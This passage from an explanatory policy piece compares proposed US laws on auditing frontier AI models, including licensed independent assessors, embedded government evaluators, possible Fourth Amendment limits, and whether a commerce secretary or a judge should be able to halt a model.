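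Legislators have proposed ways to make auditors more independent. The original FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Department license independent assessors, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Another federal body would review the market for assessors every year, including whether they were independent and whether there were enough of them. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay new models as effectively as a ban. The bill reduces this risk by requiring continuous outside assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

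Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). That would rule out the most direct form of pressure, but an evaluator could still worry about losing the next contract.

The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider it the strongest of the three main bills in Congress (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The other two, the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE draft would also let the government's AI testing centre require "specified levels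 of meaningful human oversight", which could stop a company from fully automating its AI research.

Government evaluators working inside a company could see models that never reach the public, and their pay wouldn't depend on the company. They would also make it harder for the company to hide problems behind commercial secrecy. But qualified evaluators would be hard to find, because nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight to the private sector, according to Hatheway. Hatheway also reports that private owners control nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, so evaluators might need the company's help to run their tests. An evaluator who worked beside the company's engineers for years might also come to share their outlook, or hope to join them on a much higher salary. Regular rotation would reduce this risk, but each new evaluator would have to learn the system from scratch.

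Giving auditors access may also be unconstitutional. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the provisions on auditors' access in Anthropic's draft might conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Permanent government evaluators would probably face a similar challenge. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not apply until mid-2028.

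Critics also disagree about who should be able to stop a model. Hatheway argues that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, so someone must have the power to act on an evaluator's findings. The original FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary power to suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Bullock warned that a president who disliked a company could abuse such a power. The concern is plausible, since CNA reports that Washington had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in 2026.

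Anthropic's draft would have a federal judge decide, at the Commerce Department's request. A judge would be harder for a president to control, but would know less about AI, and the model could stay in use during the hearing. Congress could let the commerce secretary order a halt of a few days that would lapse unless a judge extended it.
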